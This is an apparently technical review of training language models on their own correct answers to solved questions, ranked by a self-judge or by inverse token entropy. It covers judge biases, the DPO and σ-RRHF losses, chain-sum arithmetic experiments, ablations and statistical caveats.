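A judge's preference for one position mostly adds noise. Sampling order is unrelated to quality, so this preference pulls the judge's accuracy towards chance but not below it. A judge can favour worse completions systematically only by responding to something in the text.

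### Length, style and familiar text

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity, style and self-preference among the known biases of language-model judges. Judges are usually thought to favour long answers. The worked comparisons in the self-judge's prompt counter this by describing extra steps as redundant, but they could overcorrect. The comparisons also reward tidy layout, and DPO can then exaggerate that preference.

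Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than wrong answers from a similarly capable model.

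Results conflict on whether models favour their own answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had produced each answer. When answers were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, whatever the true source. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong effect on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no favouritism, was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognized as its own.

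All eight completions have the same author, so favouritism towards an author can't distort the self-judge's ranking. A preference for familiar wording could, since some completions are more typical of the model than others. The rubric experiments suggest that familiarity only partly explains favouritism, because the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 among the outputs most predictable to the judge. In the experiments by Hiss and colleagues, the self-judge did not consistently favour the completions that the model had written with the most confidence. The rank correlation between its win rates and inverse entropy averaged 0.16 on chain sums and −0.20 on word problems, so a preference for predictable text can't be the main reason for its choices.

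### From open-ended requests to solved questions

Self-judging first attracted attention on tasks that have no answer key. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each open-ended request, graded each one out of five, and was then trained with DPO to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest. Two rounds of this training raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 9.9% to 20.4%. The answers also became longer, which may account for some of the gain.

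That method trains the model only to answer, so any improvement in its judging is a by-product. Meta-Rewarding (Wu et al., 2025) adds a third role, in which the model compares its own judgments, and trains the model on the better judgments as well as the better answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests. Changing the judge during training also creates new risks.

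Later methods in the survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues give the judge a more reliable basis for its verdicts. Self-Taught Evaluators starts from human-written instructions, constructs a better and a worse response to each, and keeps the judge's reasoning only when it reaches the intended verdict. Process-based Self-Rewarding has the model compare individual steps of mathematical solutions. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that many of these methods still depend on people for initial training data, prompts or the format of the judging.

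The early gains are weak evidence that self-judgment helps on questions the model already answers correctly. They came from open-ended requests, where answers can differ in content and helpfulness, and AlpacaEval measures much the same qualities that the judge was grading. Hiss and colleagues rank answers by presentation and reasoning, then measure accuracy on harder problems, so their judge has to favor qualities that also help the model solve those problems.

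*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to the case of solved questions. It trains coding agents, which edit software over many steps, and sorts their runs by whether the result passed the tests. The model then compares summaries of two runs with the same outcome, shown in random order, and looks for cleaner behaviour among the passes and better progress among the failures. It compares every pair in groups of up to four runs, and uses a Swiss-style tournament for larger groups because that needs fewer comparisons. Judging is easier here than in the chain-sum experiments, because the model also sees a reference solution and because long runs can differ in obvious ways.

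### Is judging easier than answering?

A common argument for self-judging is that recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. This argument has some merit when some of the answers are wrong. If two solutions end in different numbers, at least one contains a mistake, and the judge can look for the step where they diverge. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a majority vote of judge prompts picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 87.9% of the time.

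Solved questions remove that clue, and the judges described earlier seemed to rely heavily on the final answer. The model already answers these questions correctly eight times out of eight, so judging can't be usefully easier than answering here. To help with harder questions, the judge has to pick out the procedure that will work on them, without an answer key. A model that could do this reliably would have an ability that its own answers don't yet show.

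A better defence is that even a fairly inaccurate judge could give a usable signal, because each win rate combines seven comparisons. Suppose the judge picks the better of any two completions 60% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The best of the eight completions would then have a higher win rate than the worst in 68% of cases, the same win rate in 15% and a lower one in 17%.

But adding up the comparisons averages out the judge's errors only if they are independent, and a bias about style produces the same error each time. If the judge tends to mark down checking steps, a completion that checks its result is at a disadvantage in all seven comparisons, and adding them up makes the bias more visible in the ranking.

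## Token-level entropy as a measure of answer quality

Token-level entropy requires no extra text, because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes a completion. *ERR+* (2026), a paper on making models' reasoning more efficient, treats the calculation as adding no compute. A self-judge has to read completions two at a time and write an analysis of each pair, so scoring a group of eight takes 28 written comparisons with a self-judge and eight entropy scores without one.

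### From token probabilities to a score

Let $\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability of token $v$ from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, given the question $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. The entropy at step $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is $0.99 \times 0.010 + 0.01 \times 4.605 \approx 0.06$. If all 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, it is about 11.9.

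Hiss and colleagues average these values over the $T$ tokens of a completion and take the inverse, so that a more confident completion gets a higher score:

$$r^H = \frac{1}{\max(\bar H, \epsilon)}, \qquad \bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ and only prevents division by zero. Taking the inverse doesn't change how completions rank by confidence, but it widens the gaps between the most confident ones. Lowering the mean entropy from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the score from 10 to 20, while lowering it from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the score from about 1.82 to 2. This matters for any training method that uses the size of the gaps as well as the order.

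### Other measures of confidence

The entropy at a step depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens, regardless of which one is drawn. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats, but the surprisal is 0.01 if the likely token is drawn and 4.6 if the unlikely one is. Over many draws from the same probabilities, the average surprisal approaches the entropy, but the two can differ widely in a single completion.

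The following made-up completions show the difference. The model is certain of every token except at the choices listed.

| Completion | Mean entropy | Mean surprisal | Whole-sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 tokens, one 99-to-1 choice, unlikely token drawn | 0.006 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| B: 10 tokens, one even choice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| C: 20 tokens, two even choices | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

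A ranks first by mean entropy but last by mean surprisal. Whole-sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the drawn tokens, so it is half as large for C as for B, even though C is no less certain per token. As a reward, it therefore favours short answers. The names of these measures can be misleading. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "trajectory-level entropy" for the mean log-probability of the drawn tokens, which is mean surprisal with the sign reversed.

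Self-certainty is the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi)$, which measures how far the next-token probabilities $\pi$ are from an even spread $U$ over the vocabulary. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that entropy corresponds to the same divergence with $U$ and $\pi$ swapped. The swap has a large effect because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including the thousands the model would almost never write. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.1. If two tokens have almost 0.5 each and the other two have one in a million each, the entropy is 0.69 and the self-certainty is 5.9, so the even split between two tokens is the more confident prediction by self-certainty.

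Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, applies to a question, not a single completion. The evaluator samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Eight answers that split six to two give 0.56 nats. If the evaluator groups by final answer, a solved question always gives zero, so semantic entropy can't rank its completions. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about one line of reasoning. Ranking completions requires a measure of the second kind.

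### Its record as an error predictor

Before the current interest in reasoning, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) used the mean-entropy formula in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* to predict how people would rate machine translations of Wikipedia sentences. They assumed that a word is likely to be right when the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates. Across six language pairs, the correlation with the ratings ranged from about 0.15 to 0.61.

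These ratings were on a scale of 1 to 100, so they come closer to ranking correct completions than right-or-wrong marks do. But the correlations compare translations of different sentences, so they may partly reflect that difficult sentences get high-entropy, poor translations. That pattern doesn't help in choosing among eight answers to the same question.

Hiss and colleagues cite work on semantic entropy as evidence that uncertainty predicts quality in question answering. This support is indirect at best, because semantic entropy differs from token-level entropy and is zero on the questions they train on.

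More recently, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested token entropy on mathematical reasoning in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*. They scored each step of a solution by its entropy and compared the scores with those of a separate model trained to detect faulty steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation was 0.52 on GSM8K, 0.25 on MATH500 and 0.27 on a set of university-level and olympiad problems. Entropy had the highest correlation of the six measures they tried, though a score based on surprisal reached 0.50 on GSM8K. In a harder test that included steps the checking model was unsure about, a correct step had lower entropy than an incorrect one between 53% and 72% of the time, depending on the model and the problems, compared with 50% by chance.

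They also used entropy to pick one of six complete answers to the same question, which is closer to what a trainer needs. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's lowest-entropy answer was correct 56.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote among the six. So on at least 30% of the questions, the lowest-entropy answer was wrong even though another of the six was correct.

Inverse entropy averages over the whole text and weights every token equally, which may be part of the problem. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens, especially the final answer, tracked accuracy best, while confidence in the early tokens hardly tracked it. *ERR+* found that the running average of entropy fell sharply after an exploratory start in correct solutions, but fell less in incorrect ones.

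The signal also varies by model. *Think Just Enough* (2025) found no significant difference (p = 0.230) in entropy between right and wrong answers by Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper treats this as evidence that standard instruction-tuned models lack a usable entropy signal. That conclusion seems too broad, because entropy predicted correctness better than chance for both instruction-tuned models Ma and colleagues tested, particularly on GSM8K.

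Calibration is a stricter test because it requires answers given with 90% confidence to be right 90% of the time. It is usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports much larger errors on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so their confidence hardly varied from question to question. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the calibration error of confidence based on token log-probabilities rose from 0.186 at the start of the reasoning to 0.312 seven steps later. A poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers correctly if it is overconfident by the same amount on all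 of them, but confidence that hardly varies is a more serious problem for ranking.

### Why it could still rank correct answers

All of this evidence is about telling right from wrong. On a solved question, entropy has to pick up something else to be useful.

Inverse entropy ranks answers similarly to the strong judge, which is one reason to think it measures quality. Hiss and colleagues ranked the correct completions of each solved question by inverse entropy and by Qwen3-30B's verdicts. The rank correlation averaged 0.44 on chain sums and 0.56 on GSM8K, and it was positive for 89% and 94% of the questions, compared with about half expected for unrelated rankings. These results are more relevant than the translation results because they compare correct answers to the same question. But they don't establish that the preferred completions are more robust, because the judge comes from the same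 Qwen3 family and both rankings could simply favour tidy, conventional text.

Entropy can also reveal near misses. Suppose two completions of a chain sum are both correct, but at one digit the model gave the right token a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.99 in the second, with the remaining probability on a single wrong digit. Both earn a correctness reward of 1, although the first was lucky, and the entropy at that digit is 0.67 in the first and 0.06 in the second. Differences in reliability add up on longer sums, so a completion with low entropy on its digits may follow a procedure that will still work on harder problems.

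Hiss and colleagues propose a similar idea, which they call model compatibility. They suggest that low-entropy completions may be solutions the model "can already represent stably", so that training on them reinforces computations it performs robustly. A judge's preferences, by contrast, may push the model towards solutions that don't suit it. They offer this as one possible reason inverse entropy worked better than the strong judge on chain sums, but none of their experiments isolates it. One could test it by ranking completions by the entropy of their digits alone, and then by the entropy of the surrounding words. If the conjecture is right, ranking by digits should give most of the benefit.

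A difficulty with training on very confident completions is that imitating most of their tokens barely changes the model, which already predicts them with near-certainty. Any benefit would have to come from the few points where completions diverge. At those points, training could make the model choose the path that it then follows most reliably. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) is partly consistent with this. Most tokens in the mathematical reasoning it examined had low entropy, and it cites earlier work in which the high-entropy minority had a disproportionate effect on training.

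Hiss and colleagues also connect low entropy to instruction tuning. Training after pretraining generally lowers a model's token-level entropy, so picking a base model's most confident completions may approximate the more structured text that instruction tuning would produce. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned model solved many more questions at the first attempt than the base model, so even a partial imitation could be useful. But low entropy doesn't show that a completion resembles instruction-tuned text, because a phrase repeated twenty times also tends to have low entropy. The argument also gives no reason to expect a gain for a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

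### What a correctness filter removes and what it leaves

Some objections to entropy matter less for solved questions. Inverse entropy would rank a wrong answer written with near-certainty above a correct one written with less certainty, but the filter admits only correct answers. The filter also excludes completions that repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit, since they never give an answer.

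Errors that don't change the final answer still go undetected when their tokens have low entropy. For example, if the false remark about the order of operations in the longer chain-sum completion had low entropy, it improves that completion's score.

Padding can also raise a completion's score without changing its reasoning. For example, a 60-token completion might have ten tokens that are even choices between two options and fifty with an entropy of 0.02 nats each. Its mean entropy is 0.13 and its score is about 7.6. Adding 40 tokens of boilerplate at 0.01 nats each lowers the mean to 0.083 and raises the score to 12. He et al. found that models trained directly to lower this average learned to pad their answers with repetition. A model can't add padding while a fixed set of stored completions is being scored, but the ranking can still favour the completions with the most routine text.

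The same bias could occasionally help. A completion that repeats its calculation as a check would probably get a better entropy score, because the model can copy most of the digits from the first pass. The self-judge's prompt treats such checks as unnecessary, so the two signals may conflict.

Harmless choices of wording also affect the score. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) calls this "benign variability" and argues that it makes token entropy an insufficient measure of uncertainty in the reasoning. An even choice between starting a sentence with "So" or "Therefore" adds 0.69 nats, about twelve times as much as a digit with a 1% chance of being wrong, though only the digit could make the answer wrong. A concise completion with few such choices can therefore rank above a wordier one that does the arithmetic more reliably.

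The hardest case for this measure is a better method that the model rarely uses. Starting with an unusual token does not itself worsen the score, because the entropy at that step is the same whichever token is sampled, so all eight completions have identical entropy at the first token. The score worsens later if the model is less sure how to continue a method it has seldom used. For this reason, working digit by digit and writing out every borrow might score badly even if it carries over best to long sums.

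The filter does not affect this case, since the unusual method also gets the right answer. If the method would stay unreliable for this model even after training, the low score is appropriate, as the compatibility conjecture implies. If the model would master the method with practice, the low score is a mistake, because ranking by entropy gives low priority to the completions the model most needs to learn from.

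## Training on ranked correct answers: the arithmetic experiment

Hiss and colleagues tried two training methods for turning the rankings into changes in the model's token probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the best and the worst completion in each group. The other method, σ-RRHF, uses the whole ranking and also trains the model to imitate the top completion.

### One pair per question: DPO

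In earlier preference training, developers fitted a reward model to people's choices between answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward under a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss.

They start from the model that best balances a reward $r$ against a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. This model has a known form:

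$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible answer, but $Z$ is the same for two answers to the same question. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The subtraction removes $Z$ and leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

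$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the other answer.

For a solved question, Hiss and colleagues take the highest-scoring completion as $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one as $y_l$. They skip the question if all eight scores are equal. They do not use the other six completions, and the size of the score gap does not affect the loss.

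The trained model starts identical to the reference, so the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen completion by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, so the pair still has a strong effect on the model. With $\beta = 5$, the expression is 25 and the loss is practically zero. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

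A pair's influence fades as the model learns to separate the two answers. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the log-probability of preferred summaries and lowered that of rejected ones without this fading weight, the model repeated the word "when" over and over.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the chosen completion fell by 2 and the rejected one by 7. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call such a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". They link the effect to pairs of answers with similar representations inside the model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) tries to reduce the problem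 by giving the rejected answer less weight in the loss.

Two correct completions of the same chain sum usually contain the same intermediate results and differ mainly in wording and layout. Raising the probability of one and lowering the probability of the other probably cancels much of the training on the shared arithmetic, so that the model learns mostly about presentation. Imitation avoids this cancellation because it raises the probability of every digit in the completion.

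Combining DPO with imitation can work better than either alone. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K with pairs of a correct and a wrong completion. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8% with DPO alone, to 65.2% with imitation of correct completions alone, and to 73.1% with DPO plus an imitation term. The log-probability of the correct completions fell during training under plain DPO but rose with the added term. Each pair included a wrong completion to learn to avoid, so the size of the gain may not carry over to questions the model already answers correctly.

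### The whole ranking: σ-RRHF

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced its combination of a rank loss and an imitation loss as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences. The method first computes each completion's average log-probability per token, $p_i = \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the completion's length. The rank loss then penalizes every pair in which the completion with the lower reward has the higher $p$, and the imitation loss trains the model on the completion with the highest reward.

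Yuan and colleagues tested the method on dialogue, using a reward model to rank responses. Removing the rank loss lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14, but multiplying its weight by 10 or 100 also gave worse results. They call the method a "best-of-n learner" because the trained model's average reward was close to that of the best response in each training group.

Hiss and colleagues add a weight that depends on the difference between the two scores:

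$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{top}}\mid x) + \lambda\sum_{(a,b)} w_{ab}\,\max(0,\;p_b-p_a), \qquad w_{ab} = \sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

The sum runs over every pair in which completion $a$ scores higher than completion $b$. The completion with the highest score is $y_{\text{top}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the ranking term. Unlike DPO, this loss contains no reference model, so only the imitation term limits how far the model drifts.

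Here is a made-up group of three:

| Completion | Win rate | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| C | 0 | −0.15 |

DPO would train on A against C and leave out B. σ-RRHF penalizes only the misordered pair, A and B, because the model assigns B a higher probability although A has the better score. The penalty is $\sigma(0.5)\times 0.02 \approx 0.62 \times 0.02 \approx 0.012$, multiplied by $\lambda$. Training can reduce it by making A more probable or B less probable, and it disappears once A is as probable as B. DPO would keep widening the gap between A and C even though they are already in the right order.

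In this example, the ranking term is much weaker than the imitation term. Hiss and colleagues report using $\lambda = 0.1$ for their runs on hard questions and word problems. At that setting, the misordered pair pushes A's average log-probability up with a strength of 0.06, while the imitation term pushes it up with a strength of 1 if the software averages that term over tokens. The published formula sums over tokens, which would make the imitation term even stronger. The ranking term matters more when many pairs are out of order.

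The logistic weight also has a different range for each of the two quality signals. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and the weight stays between 0.50 and 0.73. Inverse entropy has no upper limit. For example, mean entropies of 0.1 and 0.2 give scores of 10 and 5, a gap of 5, and a weight of 0.99. The published formulas don't put the two kinds of score on the same scale, so the same kind of mistake in the model's ordering can receive a larger penalty under inverse entropy. The weights differ by less than a factor of two, though, which is probably too little to explain much of the results.

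A bigger difference is that inverse entropy resembles the quantity the rank loss orders. That quantity, the average log-probability $p_i$, is the negative of the mean surprisal, which is usually close to the mean entropy. Completions with low entropy will therefore usually have a high $p_i$ already, and few pairs will start out in the wrong order. If so, σ-RRHF with inverse entropy mostly trains the model to imitate its most confident correct completion.

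### The sums and the training sets

The chain sums come from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check answers. The programs can produce practically unlimited questions at a chosen difficulty. For chain sums, the difficulty depends on the number of terms and the number of digits in each.

Hiss and colleagues generated sums with 6 to 10 terms of 6 to 10 digits and sampled eight completions for each from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The sums with eight correct completions form the same-range training set. A second, easier set comes from sums with 3 to 6 terms of 3 to 6 digits, excluding sums with 6 terms of 6 digits because they also occur in the harder range. This set is used to test whether training on short sums helps with long ones.

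The same-range set is probably much easier than the range it comes from, because most of the sums that pass the eight-out-of-eight filter come from the easy end. The base model's solve rate is 56% on sums with six six-digit terms and 7% on sums with ten ten-digit terms. If all sums of the same size were equally hard, about 1% of the smaller sums and fewer than one in a billion of the larger ones would pass the filter.

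Some of those sums may have passed by luck. Hiss and colleagues looked for features that made some six-term sums of six-digit numbers easier than others, including the number of additions, the size of the numbers and the largest intermediate result. The solve rate stayed between 55% and 63% whichever feature they used to divide the sums. Other features could still matter, but none they checked would explain a solve rate near 100%. Luck is less of a problem in the easier set, three-term sums of three-digit numbers, because more than half of those would pass the filter at the model's average solve rate of 93%.

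All methods used the same pool of training completions and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The test had 200 held-out sums, with eight completions sampled for each. The test seems to lean towards harder sums, because the base model's pass@1 on it was 10.63%, while its solve rate averages about 28% across the 25 combinations of length and size in the harder range. Different sampling settings could also account for some of that gap.

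### What training changed

| Training | Ranked by | pass@1, same range | pass@1, easier set | pass@8, same range | pass@8, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.63 | 10.63 | 51.50 | 51.50 |
| SFT | – | 19.38 | 14.62 | 55.50 | 51.00 |
| DPO | Self-judge | 13.97 | 13.56 | 52.75 | 53.00 |
| DPO | Inverse entropy | 16.28 | 13.91 | 58.75 | 53.75 |
| σ-RRHF | Self-judge | 21.16 | 18.75 | 54.75 | 56.00 |
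| σ-RRHF | Inverse entropy | 29.25 | 22.35 | 61.75 | 59.25 |
| σ-RRHF | Strong judge | – | 19.69 | – | 58.00 |

The best result, 29.25%, is 18.62 points above the base model. Plain imitation of correct completions accounts for 8.75 of those points, and σ-RRHF with inverse entropy adds the other 9.87. On the easier set, imitation adds 3.99 points and σ-RRHF a further 7.73. Moving to easier sums cut the gain from imitation by more than half, but cut the additional gain from σ-RRHF by only about a fifth. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that something beyond plain imitation carries over to harder sums.

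The extra 9.87 points don't measure the effect of the rank loss alone. For their runs on hard questions, Hiss and colleagues describe SFT as training equally on all correct completions. If they used SFT the same way here, σ-RRHF differs from it both by imitating only the lowest-entropy completion and by adding a ranking penalty. A run that imitated only that completion, without the penalty, would separate the two effects, but the published results on solved questions don't include one.

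DPO scored below SFT on pass@1 with both signals on both sets. With the self-judge, its results were almost the same on both sets. It did better on pass@8, particularly with inverse entropy on the same-range set, where it scored 58.75% against SFT's 55.50%.

Most of the improvement is in consistency. Before training, the model was right an average of 1.7 times out of eight on the sums it solved at least once. After σ-RRHF with inverse entropy, it averaged 3.8. The share of sums it solved at least once also rose, by about 10 percentage points.

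A modest improvement at each step could produce this result. If a sum has seven equally reliable operations and errors are independent, a success rate of 10.63% corresponds to getting each operation right 73% of the time, and 29.25% corresponds to 84%.

The test's sampling settings narrow down where that improvement can have come from. The evaluators used a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. Suppose the model gives one digit a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025, and top-p then removes the less likely digit, assuming the software applies the two settings in the usual order. In a two-way choice, any option with a probability above about 85% is always chosen, so raising a correct digit's probability above 90% would not improve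 the score. Training must have changed steps where no option was clearly the most probable, or where a wrong digit had a high probability.

### Separating the parts of σ-RRHF

To see which parts of the loss matter, Hiss and colleagues removed them one at a time. They did this only on hard questions, defined as sums that the base model got right at most twice in eight attempts. The self-judge ranked the answers, and the test was the same as before.

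| Training on hard questions | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63 | 51.50 |
| SFT | 30.19 | 73.00 |
| DPO, random correct and wrong completions | 29.56 | 60.50 |
| DPO, correct and wrong completions picked by self-judge | 34.94 | 62.00 |
| σ-RRHF | 39.75 | 77.50 |
| σ-RRHF without imitation | 6.69 | 28.00 |
| σ-RRHF without the cut-off at zero | 36.56 | 74.00 |
| σ-RRHF without the logistic weight | 39.62 | 77.00 |

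Without imitation, the model became worse than before training. Like DPO's loss, the rank loss alone can fall while every completion becomes less probable, and it has no reference model to limit how far the probabilities move. Removing the cut-off at zero, so that the loss keeps separating pairs already in order, lowered the score by about 3 points. The logistic weight made almost no difference, which is another reason to doubt that its unequal treatment of the two signals matters much. But this run used only win rates, whose weights cover a narrow range.

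The rank loss also contributed little. Hiss and colleagues compared several values of $\lambda$ with $\lambda = 0$, which trains the model only to imitate the completion the judge ranked first. Dong and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as RAFT. The best setting raised pass@1 by 1.1 points, another raised pass@8 by 1.5 points, and values of 0.5 or more made the results worse. So nearly all of the 9.6-point advantage over SFT on hard questions came without the rank loss.

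That is odd if the advantage comes from choosing better completions. A hard question has at most two correct completions out of eight, so picking the best correct one should often be the same as copying all of them. Some of the advantage may come from other differences between the runs, such as the training settings. Such differences could also explain some of the gap between SFT and σ-RRHF on solved questions, although those have eight correct completions to choose from.

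For the same reason, the ablations don't reliably show what the rank loss does on a solved question. Eight correct completions make 28 pairs, whereas two make one. Hiss and colleagues also caution that they did not repeat the ablations on the solved sets, so the parts may contribute differently there.

Plain imitation on hard sums reached 30.19% pass@1 and 73.00% pass@8, slightly above the best solved-question result on pass@1 and 11 points above it on pass@8. A trainer who has hard questions with known answers therefore gains more by imitating the few correct completions of those questions than by ranking the many correct completions of easier ones. Training on solved questions makes most sense when harder questions have run out or have no reliable answers.

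### DPO's sensitivity to the KL setting

DPO did poorly on the solved sums unless $\beta$ was far above its usual value. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Hiss and colleagues tried five values on the easier set, with the self-judge choosing the pairs:

| $\beta$ | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.06 | 26.00 |
| 0.3 | 6.50 | 31.00 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 38.00 |
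| 2 | 12.81 | 52.00 |
| 5 | 13.56 | 53.00 |

Training with the default $\beta$ halved the model's accuracy. Accuracy recovered as $\beta$ rose, which suggests much of the recovery came from limiting how much the model learned from the pairs. Even the best setting was only 2.9 points above the base model, though a $\beta$ above 5, the highest value tested, might have done slightly better.

Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for a high $\beta$ to noise in the self-judge's choices. That fits the self-judge's weak agreement with the strong judge on chain sums, where the rank correlation averaged only 0.15. But random preferences between equally good answers should mostly cancel out over many questions, so it isn't obvious why they would halve accuracy. Another possible explanation is likelihood displacement, because the two correct completions in a pair are so similar that training could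 lower the probability of both.

If noise is the problem, a more accurate judge should make DPO work at ordinary values of $\beta$. If similarity is the problem, DPO should fail at low $\beta$ even with an excellent judge, and the log-probability of the chosen completions should fall during training. The published sweep covers only the self-judge, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Razin and colleagues found that filtering out the most similar pairs preserved a model's refusals of unsafe requests better than adding an imitation term did. On solved questions, a trainer could try this by skipping groups whose best and worst completions are nearly alike.

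### How reliable the gains are

The biggest gap in the chain-sum results is the lack of a random-ranking control, which Hiss and colleagues ran on word problems but not on solved chain sums. With random scores, σ-RRHF would train the model to imitate one arbitrary correct completion per question and apply an uninformative ranking penalty. If that also reached the high twenties, the gain could not be credited to entropy. The closest substitute is the DPO comparison on hard questions, where the self-judge's pairs beat random ones by 5.4 points. But the judge chose among wrong completions as well as correct ones there, so its advantage may have come from picking more instructive mistakes.

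Random variation in the test is another concern. With 200 questions, the standard error of a pass@1 of 29.25% is between 1.1 points, if all 1,600 completions are independent, and 3.2 points, if the eight completions of each question always succeed or fail together. The standard error of pass@8 is about 3.5 points.

| Comparison of pass@1 | Difference | Largest plausible standard error |
|---|---|---|
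| σ-RRHF, inverse entropy over SFT, same range | 9.87 | 4.3 |
| σ-RRHF, inverse entropy over SFT, easier set | 7.73 | 3.9 |
| σ-RRHF, self-judge over SFT, same range | 1.78 | 4.0 |
| σ-RRHF, self-judge over SFT, easier set | 4.13 | 3.7 |
| σ-RRHF, inverse entropy over strong judge, easier set | 2.66 | 4.1 |

These standard errors treat the two results in each row as independent, but all the methods were tested on the same questions, so the true errors are probably smaller. The advantage of inverse entropy over SFT is therefore unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test questions. The self-judge's advantage on the same-range set could easily be due to chance, and so could the 2.66-point advantage of inverse entropy over the strong judge. The model-compatibility conjecture was meant to explain that second difference, which is weak evidence for it, though the conjecture may still be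 right.

The reported scores are also the best from a search over three learning rates, four batch sizes and three training lengths, plus five values of $\beta$ for DPO or of $\lambda$ for σ-RRHF. If Hiss and colleagues tried every combination, they tested 36 settings for SFT and 180 for each ranking method. Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates how good that setting is. For example, if five settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average.

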